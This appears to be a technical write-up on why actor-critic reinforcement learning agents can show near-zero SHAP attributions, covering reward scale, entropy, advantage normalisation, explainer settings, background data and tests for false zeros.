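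Other agents learn a compressed value, which *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards. No single factor converts these agents' attribution scores to units of return, because the compression is nonlinear. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, for example, uses a compression close to $\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1$, under which a rise in return from 0 to 3 counts about as much as a rise from 99 to 120.

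Multiplying a trained critic's output by 10 and recomputing the attributions cannot show whether the reward scale caused the actor's near-zero scores. The critic's scores will grow tenfold, but the actor's will stay the same whatever caused them, even if the two share most of their layers. This is because the actor's probabilities have no units of reward and the actor does not use the critic's output.

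Multiplying the actor's logits changes its probabilities, but only by strengthening or weakening the preferences it already has. Finding out which preferences it would have learned from larger or smaller rewards requires retraining it.

### How the reward scale reaches the actor

A2C and PPO usually minimise a single combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{actor}} - \beta H + w\,L_{\text{critic}}$$

Here $L_{\text{actor}}$ is the policy-gradient part, $H$ is the policy's average entropy, and $w$ is the weight of the critic's mean squared error. When the rewards grow by a factor of $c$, the parts of the gradient grow at different rates:

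| Part of the gradient | Growth | Rewards ten times smaller | Rewards ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | $c$ | 0.1 | 10 |
| Entropy bonus | none | 1 | 1 |
| Critic, in layers shared with the actor | $c$ at first, $c^2$ later | 0.1, then 0.01 | 10, then 100 |

The actor's part of the gradient grows in proportion to the advantages, but the critic's part can grow faster because its errors are multiplied by the weights of its last layer. The errors grow with the rewards and, as van Hasselt and colleagues explain, so do those weights once they have adapted. Doubling the targets then quadruples the critic's updates to the earlier layers. In a shared network with large rewards, the critic's updates can therefore determine which features the common layers represent.

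Gradient clipping limits the damage from large rewards, but it can also make the actor's updates too small. It usually shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, such as 0.5. Suppose the actor's and critic's parts of the gradient each have length 0.3 and are roughly perpendicular. The total length is about 0.42, so clipping doesn't change it. If the rewards become ten times as large, the actor's part grows to 3 and the critic's to 30, for a total of about 30.1. Clipping then divides the whole gradient by about 60, which leaves the actor's part with length 0.05, a sixth of its original length.

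This can happen even when the actor and critic share no layers, as long as one gradient limit covers both. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports a related problem with PPO agents that defended a simulated computer network. The reward was $1-k$ while the network was safe and $-k$ when it was compromised, for five values of $k$ between −0.5 and 1.5. Changing $k$ should not change the best policy, but it strongly affected performance. The researchers then gave the actor and critic separate networks and separate gradient limits, and concluded that the sign of the reward was not the main factor. They retuned other settings at the same time, so the separate limits may not fully explain the result.

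Adaptive optimisers, such as RMSprop and Adam, divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. This cancels any factor that multiplies the whole gradient, but not a change in the relative sizes of its parts. It also does little against rare, very large targets. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network to predict numbers up to 1,023, with a target of 65,535 once in every thousand examples, RMSprop did about as well as ordinary gradient descent, and Pop-Art did much better than both.

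### The balance between reward and entropy

A one-step task isolates the role of the entropy bonus. The agent makes a single choice, and training picks the probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) + \tau H(\pi)$$

The number $\tau$, called the temperature, plays the part of the entropy coefficient $\beta$. At the maximum, no small transfer of probability from one action to another can improve the total, which requires $Q(a) - \tau \log \pi(a)$ to be the same for every action. It follows that

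$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}$$

The log-odds between two actions are the difference between their Q-values divided by the temperature. With Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9 and a temperature of 0.1, the log-odds are 1 and the weaker action has probability 0.27. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises the log-odds to 10 and lowers the weaker action's probability to 0.00005. The better action and the ratio between the two Q-values stay the same.

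To see what this does to attributions, let the weaker action's Q-value depend on a feature $x$ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It is 0.7 when $x = 0$ and 0.9 when $x = 1$, while the stronger action's Q-value stays at 1.0. These are the results for the weaker action in a state where $x = 1$:

| Reward multiplier | Probability when $x = 0$ | Probability when $x = 1$ | Attribution to $x$ for the probability | Attribution to $x$ for the log-odds |
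|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.426 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 1 |
| 10 | under 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | 10 |

The probability attributions are tiny at both ends of the table. With very small rewards, the policy barely distinguishes between the actions, so the log-odds attribution is tiny too. With large rewards, the policy distinguishes sharply between them and the log-odds attribution is large, but the action is so unlikely that its probability hardly changes.

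Large rewards have this effect only because the weaker action is never the best one. If $x$ swapped the two Q-values, so that each action was best half the time, multiplying the rewards by 10 would make each action's probability switch between 0.00005 and 0.99995. The attribution to $x$ would then have a magnitude close to 0.5, compared with 0.23 at the original scale. In theory, larger rewards therefore make a policy more responsive to features that determine which action is best. If an agent trained on large rewards takes the same action everywhere, even where it isn't best, policy collapse during training is a more likely explanation than the reward scale.

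The formula also holds for longer tasks if the actor is entropy-regularised and the network can set each state's logits independently. Setting the actor's gradient to zero then gives the same expression, with $\beta$ as the temperature and the Q-values of the current policy. Multiplying $\beta$ by the same factor as the rewards leaves $Q/\beta$, and hence the policy, unchanged.

The usable range of the entropy coefficient can be narrow. *CE-GPPO* (2025) reports that when training a language model, a coefficient of 0.001 only slowed the fall in entropy, which still ended near 0.06, while 0.003 made entropy explode and performance drop. If an algorithm keeps advantages in units of reward, dividing the rewards by three shifts the balance between the reward and entropy terms as much as tripling the coefficient.

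### Advantage normalisation

Many implementations remove the reward scale from the actor's gradient by standardising the advantages in each batch:

$$\hat{A}_t^{\,\text{norm}} = \frac{\hat{A}_t - \text{mean}(\hat{A})}{\text{std}(\hat{A}) + 10^{-8}}$$

Advantages of 1.4, 0.2, −0.6 and −1.0 become about 1.32, 0.19, −0.57 and −0.94. Multiplying the original advantages by ten, to 14, 2, −6 and −10, gives the same four results to any practical precision.

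Whether this happens depends on the algorithm and the software. Qian and colleagues trained their agents with Stable Baselines3, a widely used library. Its default settings appear in Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.a2c.a2c* and Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*:

| Default setting | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise advantages | No | Yes, in each minibatch of 64 steps |
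| Entropy coefficient | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of the critic's loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Limit on gradient length | 0.5, for actor and critic together | 0.5, for actor and critic together |
| Steps per copy of the environment before an update | 5 | 2,048 |

The Stable Baselines3 documentation describes advantage normalisation as a modification of the original PPO algorithm, so an implementation called PPO does not necessarily normalise advantages.

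Under these defaults, the size of the rewards affects the scale of A2C's actor gradient but not PPO's. If Qian and colleagues kept the defaults, clipping put A2C's and PPO's rewards on the same scale, but that scale still affected the two actors differently. Retraining the A2C agents with normalised advantages would be a quick test of whether this matters.

The reward scale can still affect PPO despite normalisation. The critic learns returns in units of reward, and its gradient counts towards the shared limit. PPO can also clip changes in the critic's estimates. This option is off by default, but according to a comment in the code, the clipping depends on the reward scale.

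Normalizing the advantages also changes the meaning of the entropy coefficient, because the entropy bonus is now weighed against advantages measured in standard deviations instead of units of reward. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change that balance, so anyone who multiplies the coefficient to match will change it.

With the default coefficient of zero, there is no entropy bonus to balance. The library's predecessor, Stable Baselines, used 0.01 for A2C, so "A2C with default settings" can mean two different training objectives. PPO can also settle on a policy too early without a bonus. In a navigation task in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025), a PPO agent with a coefficient of zero got stuck in front of a wall, although actions elsewhere had positive advantages.

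### Clipping rewards can change the best policy

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best, but clipping them can. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man can take a route with six pellets worth 25 points each or catch a ghost worth 400. The ghost is worth more than twice as much as the six pellets together, but after clipping the pellets earn 6 and the ghost earns 1.

van Hasselt and colleagues saw this difference in trained agents. Their agent with clipped rewards showed no more interest in ghosts than in pellets, while the Pop-Art agent, which learned from the real scores, actively hunted ghosts. If a feature indicates whether ghosts are edible, a near-zero attribution might be correct for an agent with clipped rewards and a warning sign for one trained on the full score.

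Agents with clipped rewards sometimes play better. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly and move on to the next level, whereas the agent with clipped rewards shot anything that moved and scored more in the long run. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) argues that clipping works well on Atari because collecting many rewards of any size happens to suit the design of many of the games.

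Clipping rewards does not put all tasks on one scale. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that returns also depend on how often rewards arrive and how well the agent plays. Even with clipped rewards, the typical gradient size varied by almost four orders of magnitude across the 57 Atari games that van Hasselt and colleagues tested.

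### Experiments with rescaled rewards

The published experiments measure performance, so they can show that the reward scale can ruin a policy, but not how often the scale produces near-zero attributions.

The early evidence came from algorithms that learn Q-values. In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN on 57 games. Without reward clipping, typical gradient sizes varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate worked for all of them. Pop-Art reduced the spread to less than two orders of magnitude, and the resulting agents did at least as well as those with clipped rewards on 32 of the 57 games.

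In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) multiplied the rewards of DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, by different constants and trained five agents per setting. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agents failed to learn at multipliers below 0.01. The effects differed between tasks and changed when the researchers added layer normalisation, which standardises the activity inside the network. Unlike A2C and PPO, DDPG trains its actor by following the slope of the critic's Q-value, so these results may not transfer to those algorithms.

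Hessel and colleagues extended Pop-Art to actor-critic agents by dividing the actor's advantages by $\sigma$ as well. They trained a single agent, IMPALA, on all 57 Atari games at once and compared its scores with a human player's, which count as 100%:

| Median score | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

The steep drop to 0.3% comes from an unusually hard case, in which a single network had to learn every game and the games with large scores dominated its updates. This cannot happen to an agent that learns only one game.

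A2C fails on Catch when rewards are multiplied by 0.001 or by 1,000. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Pop-Art raised the score at the 1,000 multiplier to 0.996, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, but at the 0.001 multiplier the score stayed at 0.005. The two failures therefore probably have different causes.

The temperature formula can explain why learning failed at a reward multiplier of 0.001. The agents had an entropy coefficient of 0.01. Catching the ball normally gives a reward of 1 and missing it gives −1, so at this multiplier the difference in return is 0.002, or a fifth of the coefficient. Even in a state where the move decides between a catch and a miss, the formula gives odds of only $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2 to 1, in favour of the right move. The training objective then rewards near-random play, and reducing the coefficient to 0.00001 should restore learning.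 Pop-Art would not help if the version in these tests normalised the critic but not the actor's advantages.

When rewards are multiplied by 1,000, the entropy bonus is too small to matter, and Pop-Art's success suggests that the problem is oversized updates instead. The critic is the most likely cause, because its gradient and the actor's shared a limit of 0.5.

The same A2C agents were much less sensitive to reward scale on Breakout than on Freeway, both from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. On Breakout, they kept 77% of their usual reward rate at a multiplier of 0.01 and 92% at 100. On Freeway, they kept 0.3% at 0.01, 0.6% at 0.1 and 70% at 100. Rewards were about nine times rarer on Freeway, which may have left the differences between its Q-values too small to outweigh the entropy bonus.

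A2C can also fail this badly when the reward scale is fine, so a collapsed agent is not in itself evidence of a badly chosen scale. When the software hid the ends of episodes from the agent, its score on Catch fell from 0.996 to 0.0007, and an artificial signal every 29 steps brought it back to 0.992.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) tested six entropy coefficients and a rescaled reward on PPO agents that adjusted the settings of a search algorithm. Higher coefficients made the policy fluctuate without converging. Rescaling the reward kept the policy varied for longer, but with more training the agents got stuck on the same poor policy as before, so a short experiment would have wrongly suggested that rescaling solved the problem.

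### Retraining at several reward scales

The direct test is to retrain the agent with different reward multipliers and see whether its attributions change. The design below is a proposal based on the derivations above, not an established procedure.

1. Choose multipliers on both sides of the original scale, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Apply them after any clipping, because a reward of 400 and a reward of 4 have the same sign. Check the recorded advantages before normalisation to confirm that the change got through.
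2. Train at each multiplier with the original entropy coefficient. Then train again with the coefficient multiplied by the same factor as the rewards. Keep the learning rate, network and number of training steps fixed.
3. Use the same random seeds in every condition, so that the agents start from the same weights. Henderson and colleagues show why a few seeds are not enough: they split ten runs with identical settings into two groups of five, and the average learning curves differed significantly. With ten seeds, the design needs 90 runs, since the two versions coincide at a multiplier of 1.
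4. Compute attributions for every agent on the same states, with the same background data, for both the probabilities and the log-odds. Measure each agent's return with the original rewards.

For an agent that does not normalise its advantages, such as A2C with default settings, the results can be read as follows:

| Original coefficient | Coefficient scaled with the rewards | Most likely meaning |
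|---|---|---|
| Near-zero at every multiplier | Near-zero at every multiplier | Reward scale is not the cause, at least within the tested range |
| Substantial at some multipliers only | About the same at every multiplier | The balance between reward and entropy changes the attributions |
| Substantial at some multipliers only | Substantial at the same multipliers | The scale acts through the critic, the gradient limit or the optimiser |
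| As variable between seeds as between multipliers | As variable between seeds as between multipliers | Chance in training matters more than reward scale |

If the second pattern appears and attributions in the scaled version stay near zero, the original balance is at fault, because scaling the coefficient keeps that balance the same at every multiplier. Comparing the agents trained with the original coefficient then shows which balance works better.

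In the third pattern, giving the critic its own network and gradient limit can separate the remaining routes, because it removes the critic's influence on the actor's step size. If the effect persists, the learning rate is worth checking, since with plain gradient descent, making the actor's gradient ten times larger is equivalent to making the learning rate ten times larger. That result would mean the reward scale is wrong only for these settings.

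When the entropy coefficient is zero, the two versions are identical and one set of runs is enough. For PPO with normalised advantages, the original coefficient, rather than the scaled one, keeps the balance constant, so any change in the version with the original coefficient points to the critic or the gradient limit. A change that appears only in the version with the scaled coefficient comes from the coefficient.

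The log-odds attributions and the return help to interpret each agent. If a larger multiplier shrinks the probability attributions while the log-odds attributions grow and the return stays high, the policy has become more decisive and still uses its features. If both kinds of attribution vanish and the return falls to that of random play, the agent has failed to learn. If both vanish but the return stays high, the task may not require the features, in which case changing the reward scale will not make a good policy depend on them.

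## Testing whether the explainer missed a real dependence

Retraining an agent at several reward scales can take dozens of runs. Testing the explainer takes far less compute because the agent stays fixed and only the explainer's settings change. The test looks for false zeros, which are near-zero scores for features that the explained output depends on. False zeros are most likely when an action's log-odds vary widely over the explainer's inputs but its scores are negligible.

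### How KernelSHAP computes scores

KernelSHAP can explain any function, because it only needs to run the agent on chosen inputs and record the output. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure, which for one state and one output goes as follows:

1. Choose a coalition, meaning a set of features to treat as present.
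2. Build artificial inputs. Present features keep their values from the explained state, and absent features take values from the background data.
3. Run the agent on these inputs and average the output. The average is the coalition's payoff.
4. Repeat for many coalitions.
5. Fit a linear model to the payoffs: $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the scores.

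The fit minimises the squared differences between $g$ and the payoffs. Each coalition $C$ of the $n$ features has the weight

$$w(C) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

With 16 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 1/16, while a coalition of eight has a weight of about 0.00002. The smallest and largest coalitions get the most weight because they show what happens when one feature is present alone or is the only one missing. The fit must also set the constant $\phi_0$ to the average output on the background data and make the scores add up to the explained output minus that average.

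### Feature selection and too few coalitions

KernelSHAP can set a score to exactly zero without estimating it. Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, the SHAP software has by default kept only the top ten features for each prediction and given the rest a score of zero. For an agent with 16 features, like Qian and colleagues' agents, this produces at least six zeros in every state.

The previous default dropped features only when KernelSHAP had evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions, and it used a statistical criterion to choose which ones to drop. With the default number of coalitions, this affected agents with 14 or more features. Upgrading the software can therefore create new zeros for an unchanged agent with 11 to 13 features. The GPU version of KernelSHAP in RAPIDS, a collection of data-science libraries, still uses the older default.

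If no state ever has more than ten non-zero scores, the explainer's feature selection is likely setting the rest to zero. Requesting as many features as the state has prevents this, for example with `l1_reg="num_features(16)"` for a state with 16 features. Feature selection cannot make *every* score negligible in a state where the output differs substantially from its average, because the remaining scores must still add up to that difference.

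Evaluating too few coalitions can also hide a weak dependence. By default, KernelSHAP evaluates 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature. This covers every coalition when there are up to 11 features, but only about 3% of them when there are 16. The resulting noise makes the scores change with the random seed. Doubling the number of coalitions until the scores settle removes most of this noise.

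Estimators can also disagree for reasons other than noise of this kind. *From Kernel to Permutation Estimator* (Chen, 2023) explained agents that bid in simulated advertising auctions and compared several estimators with exact enumeration. KernelSHAP's average agreement with exact enumeration was 85% with four features and 88% with eight. The permutation estimator, which reveals features one at a time in random orders, reached 99% and 94%.

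Four features have only 16 coalitions, so a shortage of coalitions cannot explain KernelSHAP's result. The estimators may have used different background states, since some of SHAP's routines silently reduce the background data. The measure of agreement also divides each error by the exact score, so a tiny error on a near-zero score counts heavily.

### Outputs and averages that hide a dependence

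The action with the highest logit, the argmax, stays the same until another logit overtakes it. Its slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the crossing points, where it is undefined. Gradient methods applied to the argmax return exact zeros for every feature in every state, or fail with an error. Shapley methods can detect a switch to another action, but they miss changes in preference too small to cause one. Explaining the log-odds instead avoids both problems.

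Plain gradients also fail when an output is saturated, meaning that it has levelled off near its limit. Suppose a motor's torque is $\tanh(5x)$ and $x$ is 1. The slope there is 0.0009, although raising $x$ from 0 to 1 increases the torque from 0 to 0.9999. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns 0.9999 to $x$. A large gap between the two methods therefore points to saturation in the explained state. If the output is saturated along the entire path from the baseline, both methods return attributions near zero, and it is better to explain the value before the tanh or, for a softmax, the log-odds.

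SHAP's "logit" option reports scores in log-odds, but it averages the probabilities before converting them, which distorts the scores. The log-odds also become infinite when an agent is very confident, because single precision rounds a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 to exactly 1. Passing KernelSHAP a function that returns differences between the agent's logits avoids both problems.

Averaging absolute scores keeps them from cancelling across states, but contributions can still cancel within a single state, as with the two features whose contributions of +0.125 and −0.125 average to zero. Recording the contributions before averaging them shows that both features matter.

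Cancellation can also come from a programming mistake. SHAP 0.45.0, released in March 2024, changed the scores for models with several outputs from a list with one entry per action to a single array with the actions along its last dimension (*Release notes*, 2026). When the explained outputs are probabilities, averaging over that dimension gives zero for every feature, because each feature's scores sum to zero across the actions. Old code that takes the first entry to get the first action's scores now gets the first state's scores.

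### Background data that hide a dependence

A Shapley score measures how the agent's output changes when values from the background data replace the real ones. If a feature has the same value in both, the replacement changes nothing, and the feature scores zero however strongly the agent responds to it. Suppose a lander is upright in the explained state and in every background state. Its tilt scores zero, even if the agent would fire a side engine as soon as the lander leaned over.

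In his auction experiments, Chen tested whether SHAP could rank features correctly by multiplying eight random features by weights from −4 to 8. The feature with a weight of 8 ranked first and the one with a weight of 0 ranked last, as expected. But multiplying a feature by 0 makes it constant, so its score had to be zero whether or not the agent would have responded to a change.

Such coincidences are more likely with a single reference state, which SHAP's documentation suggests as an option for larger problems. If the reference is the average state, any feature at its average value scores zero. Comparing the explained state with the background data one feature at a time reveals the problem, and adding background states in which the feature takes other values fixes it.

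An explainer is especially likely to miss a real dependence when the agent repeats one action. A Ms. Pac-Man agent that always pushes the joystick in one direction may spend most of each game against a wall, so its recordings cover few situations. If both the explained states and the background data come from those recordings, the scores cannot show how the policy would respond elsewhere. Qian and colleagues recorded each agent's own play, so this lack of variety could have affected their A2C results.

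A direct check is to pass screens recorded by the PPO agent through the A2C agent's network to get its 16 features. These can then serve as both the states to be explained and the background data. If the A2C scores are still near zero, narrow recordings are not the cause. If the 16 features themselves barely vary across the new screens, the earlier layers of the network barely respond to changes in the game, and the explanation has to start from the screen.

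Software defaults can also remove the states that matter. SHAP's `Independent` masker, which supplies background data for tabular features, keeps at most 100 rows unless the user raises the limit. If a situation occurs in one state out of 1,000, a random selection of 100 rows misses it about 90% of the time. Rerunning the analysis doesn't reveal the problem, because SHAP's sampling function uses a random seed of 0 by default and selects the same rows each time. Since May 2026, SHAP has logged a message when it reduces the background data.

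### How much background data is enough

Engelhardt and colleagues measured how KernelSHAP's scores depend on the amount of background data. They trained agents with TD3 and TQC, two actor-critic algorithms for continuous actions, on a lunar lander and five simulated robots. For each task they recorded ten episodes, which gave about 1,700 states for the lander and 10,000 for each robot.

They then reduced each recording to between 1 and 1,000 background states, either by random sampling or by k-means clustering, which groups similar states and uses the centre of each group. For every setting, they computed scores for the same 1,000 states and repeated each run five times. They measured error as the root mean squared difference from the scores based on 1,000 background states, in standard deviations of the action.

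In all six tasks, the error fell roughly as a power of the number of background states, $N$. The last two columns apply the fitted formulas to $N = 5$:

| Task | Features | Error, sampling | Error, clustering | Sampling, $N=5$ | Clustering, $N=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | $0.53\,N^{-0.53}$ | $0.54\,N^{-0.83}$ | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Swimmer | 8 | $0.38\,N^{-0.60}$ | $0.23\,N^{-0.97}$ | 0.14 | 0.05 |
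| Hopper | 11 | $0.50\,N^{-0.51}$ | $0.38\,N^{-0.71}$ | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Walker | 17 | $0.42\,N^{-0.47}$ | $0.36\,N^{-0.64}$ | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | $0.23\,N^{-0.49}$ | $0.15\,N^{-0.57}$ | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Ant | 27 | $0.23\,N^{-0.44}$ | $0.12\,N^{-0.43}$ | 0.11 | 0.06 |

With random sampling, the error falls approximately as $1/\sqrt{N}$, the usual rate for an average of independent samples. Clustering does better because the centres represent the recorded states more evenly, and it adds only seconds to a computation that can take hours. Engelhardt and colleagues accepted an error if it was well below the standard deviation of the scores. About five background states were enough in every task.

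Five states may be enough to identify an agent's main features, but confirming a near-zero score requires more precision. If only scores below 0.01 standard deviations count as near-zero, the fitted formulas predict that reducing the lander's error to that level would take about 120 cluster centres, and that even 1,000 randomly sampled states would not be enough.

The reference scores also come from KernelSHAP, so the experiment cannot detect errors that don't depend on the amount of background data. If the researchers used the default settings of the time, KernelSHAP dropped features in the three tasks with 17 or more. The reference scores would then contain many of the same false zeros.

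The results also do not settle how much background data a discrete policy with rare actions needs. A robot's torque varies in most states, so almost any handful of states gives a reasonable average. But the probability of a rare action may be close to zero in nearly all states and high in a few. Suppose a self-driving car brakes with probability 0.95 when an obstacle is near, which happens in 1% of states, and never otherwise. On an empty road, the obstacle feature's correct score for braking is −0.0095. Five random background states have a 95% chance of including no obstacle, in which case the score is exactly zero. If one of the five includes an obstacle, the score is −0.19.

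The choice of states to explain matters just as much. Over a representative sample, the obstacle feature's mean absolute score is about 0.02, although this feature alone determines when the car brakes. In states with an obstacle, its score is 0.94. A maximum score far above the mean is a sign of this problem, and reporting scores separately for states in which the action is likely prevents overlooking such a feature. Clustering may not help with rare actions, because using few cluster centres can merge unusual states with common ones.

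### Three ways to fill in absent features

KernelSHAP combines values from different states as if the features were independent. This is marginal filling-in, and it has two main alternatives. In the formulas below, $x_C$ stands for the known features' values in the explained state, $X$ for a random state and $X_{\bar C}$ for its values of the absent features:

- **Marginal:** $v(C) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_C, X_{\bar C})]$. The absent features vary as they do in the background data, whatever the known features are.
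- **Conditional:** $v(C) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_C = x_C]$. The absent features take only values that occur together with the known ones.
- **Causal:** $v(C) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_C = x_C)]$. The explainer calculates what the absent features would be if someone set the known features to these values. Effects of the known features change, but their causes do not.

Sarpong and Commey point out that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent. A small example shows how much they can differ. A car's warning light is on exactly when its speed is high, which is half the time. The agent brakes with probability 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other, so its average probability is 0.5. When the speed is high and the light is on, the scores must add up to 0.4. How they divide depends on the method and on which feature the agent reads:

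| Method | Agent reads only the speed: speed, light | Agent reads only the light: speed, light |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.4, 0 | 0, 0.4 |
| Conditional | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Causal | 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Only the marginal scores show which feature the network uses. The conditional scores can't separate the two features, because each can be inferred from the other. The causal scores give credit to the speed whether the network uses the speed or the light, because a high speed turns on the light.

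Correlated features can therefore create a false zero by sharing credit. If 16 features always changed together, conditional filling-in would give each one 0.4/16, or 0.025, even if the agent used only one of them. Marginal filling-in has the same effect when a network splits its dependence evenly across all 16. Small scores of the same sign across a group of correlated features indicate this problem. Treating the group as a single feature and revealing all its values at once fixes it. SHAP can also group correlated features hierarchically.

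Marginal filling-in can create impossible inputs, such as a high speed with the light off. Training never constrained how the agent responds to such inputs, so its response may hide or exaggerate a dependence.

Conditional filling-in avoids these inputs but is hard to estimate. Continuous features rarely repeat exactly, so a search for recorded states with the same value usually finds only the state being explained. Whichever feature is revealed first then accounts for the entire difference, and all features get equal scores. Identical scores therefore suggest that the estimate has failed.

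*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) shows how far the marginal and causal methods can diverge on a trained agent. The agent, trained with DDPG, moved a lever with a robotic arm. Its eight features were three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four actions moved the joints and opened or closed the gripper.

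To use causal SHAP, Remman and colleagues had to specify which features influence which. They put the target angle first, then the joints, then the gripper and the distances, and finally the lever's current angle. When the robot grasped the lever, KernelSHAP ranked the lever's current angle as the most important feature, while causal SHAP ranked it as the least important. They found the low score curious because the robot needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. They attribute it to causal SHAP assigning some of the lever angle's importance to features earlier in the order.

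A low causal score is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a feature. The order was also partly a compromise. The software required the target angle to have a place in the order, even though it does not influence the other features. The software also had no way to specify that the joints leave the gripper's opening unchanged. The marginal method is better for testing whether the network responds to a feature, provided that the artificial inputs are plausible. The causal method suits questions about how a physical change, such as moving a joint, would alter the agent's behaviour through all its consequences.

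### FastSVERL and its errors

Conditional scores become practical to compute if neural networks learn to predict them. Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL trains two networks to explain an action's probability. The first receives a state with some features masked and is trained to predict the probability that the agent assigns to an action given the full state. Several states can look the same after masking, so the network's best prediction is the average probability across those states, which is the conditional payoff.

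The second network outputs one score per feature. Training draws random coalitions with KernelSHAP's weights and adjusts the scores so that the sum of each coalition's scores matches the change in its payoff. Any remaining gap between the sum of all the scores and the required total is then divided equally among the features. Training samples actions uniformly, so rare actions appear as often as common ones, but rare states still appear less often than common states.

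Beechey and Şimşek compared the results with exact values on small versions of Mastermind. In the smallest, with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in probability. A network that output zero for everything would also meet that threshold if all the true scores were smaller than 0.1 in magnitude, so a low average error is not enough to confirm a near-zero attribution.

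In versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 features, training reached losses between about 0.001 and 0.002 for the scores of action probabilities. Beechey and Şimşek caution that these losses do not measure accuracy, because the second network is trained on the first network's approximations. If the first network misses a dependence, the second can reproduce the error perfectly and still have a low loss.

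Insufficient training can also produce false zeros. An untrained scoring network outputs values near zero, which happen to be correct for an untrained agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on its features. When Beechey and Şimşek trained the explainer alongside a DQN agent, the error jumped as the agent improved, unless the explainer was updated at least ten times for each update of the agent. The final correction can hide the problem because it divides any shortfall equally among the features. If the network outputs only zeros and the required total is 0.4, each of 16 features receives 0.025, so nearly equal scores for all features are again the warning sign.

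A simpler version of FastSVERL omits the first network and uses the agent's output in one randomly chosen state that matches the known features. On the small Mastermind task, this halved the training time and was as accurate as training on exact payoffs. It also removes one step at which the explainer can miss a dependence.

### Tests for false zeros

The quickest test is to compare the sum of the scores with the required total. The user calculates that total by running the agent directly, without the explainer's code, on the explained state and on every background state. A mismatch often means that the explainer used the wrong action or processed the inputs differently from the agent. A match is little evidence that the individual features' scores are right, because KernelSHAP and FastSVERL both force the scores to add up.

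When there are few features, exact enumeration removes the uncertainty about coalitions and feature selection. With 16 features and 100 background states, it takes about 6.6 million evaluations per explained state, which is manageable for a small network that takes extracted features as input. Ready-made software often limits exact calculation to fewer features. The R package described in *Kernel SHAP* (Mayer, 2025) offers exact values for up to 14 features, and the documentation for its *kernelshap* function says that exact calculation is the default for up to eight.

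Some agents need no enumeration at all. If a single linear layer turns the features into logits, the marginal score of feature $i$ for the log-odds of action $a$ against action $b$ is exactly

$$\phi_i = (w_{a,i} - w_{b,i})\,(x_i - \bar x_i)$$

where $w_{a,i}$ is the weight from the feature to the action's logit and $\bar x_i$ is the feature's average in the background data. The two factors separate the possible reasons for a zero. If the weights are equal, the policy's preference between the two actions does not depend on the feature. If the feature is at its average, the background data are responsible.

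Adding a known dependence to the agent tests the whole procedure and can reveal programming mistakes. For example, the user can add $0.5\,x_3$ to one action's logit and run the explainer with the same states, background data and settings. The third feature's marginal score for the log-odds of that action against any other should change by $0.5\,(x_3 - \bar x_3)$. If it doesn't, the original near-zero scores are not reliable. Repeating the test with smaller coefficients shows how weak a dependence can be before the explainer misses it. If the explainer scores action probabilities instead of log-odds, the user can compute the expected change by exact enumeration.

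The next test varies the background data and the random seed separately. Changing only the seed used to sample coalitions measures sampling noise. Changing only the background data shows whether the scores depend on which states supply the values for absent features. The new background states should come from other agents or unusual situations as well as from fresh samples of the same recording. Scores that stay near zero across all these runs are stronger evidence that the explainer hasn't missed a dependence than a single run with many background states.

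A second method can reveal errors that KernelSHAP makes under every setting. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses input gradients alongside SHAP to explain an agent that controls industrial air compressors. Both methods should explain the same log-odds when they are used to check a near-zero attribution. If the gradient is substantial but the SHAP score is near zero, the likely causes are feature selection, cancellation, or background data that resemble the explained state. If only the SHAP score is substantial, the output may be flat near the explained state and change farther away.

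Some disagreement between attribution methods is normal, however. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Agreement is also limited evidence, because two methods can both return zero when they explain the same unsuitable output.

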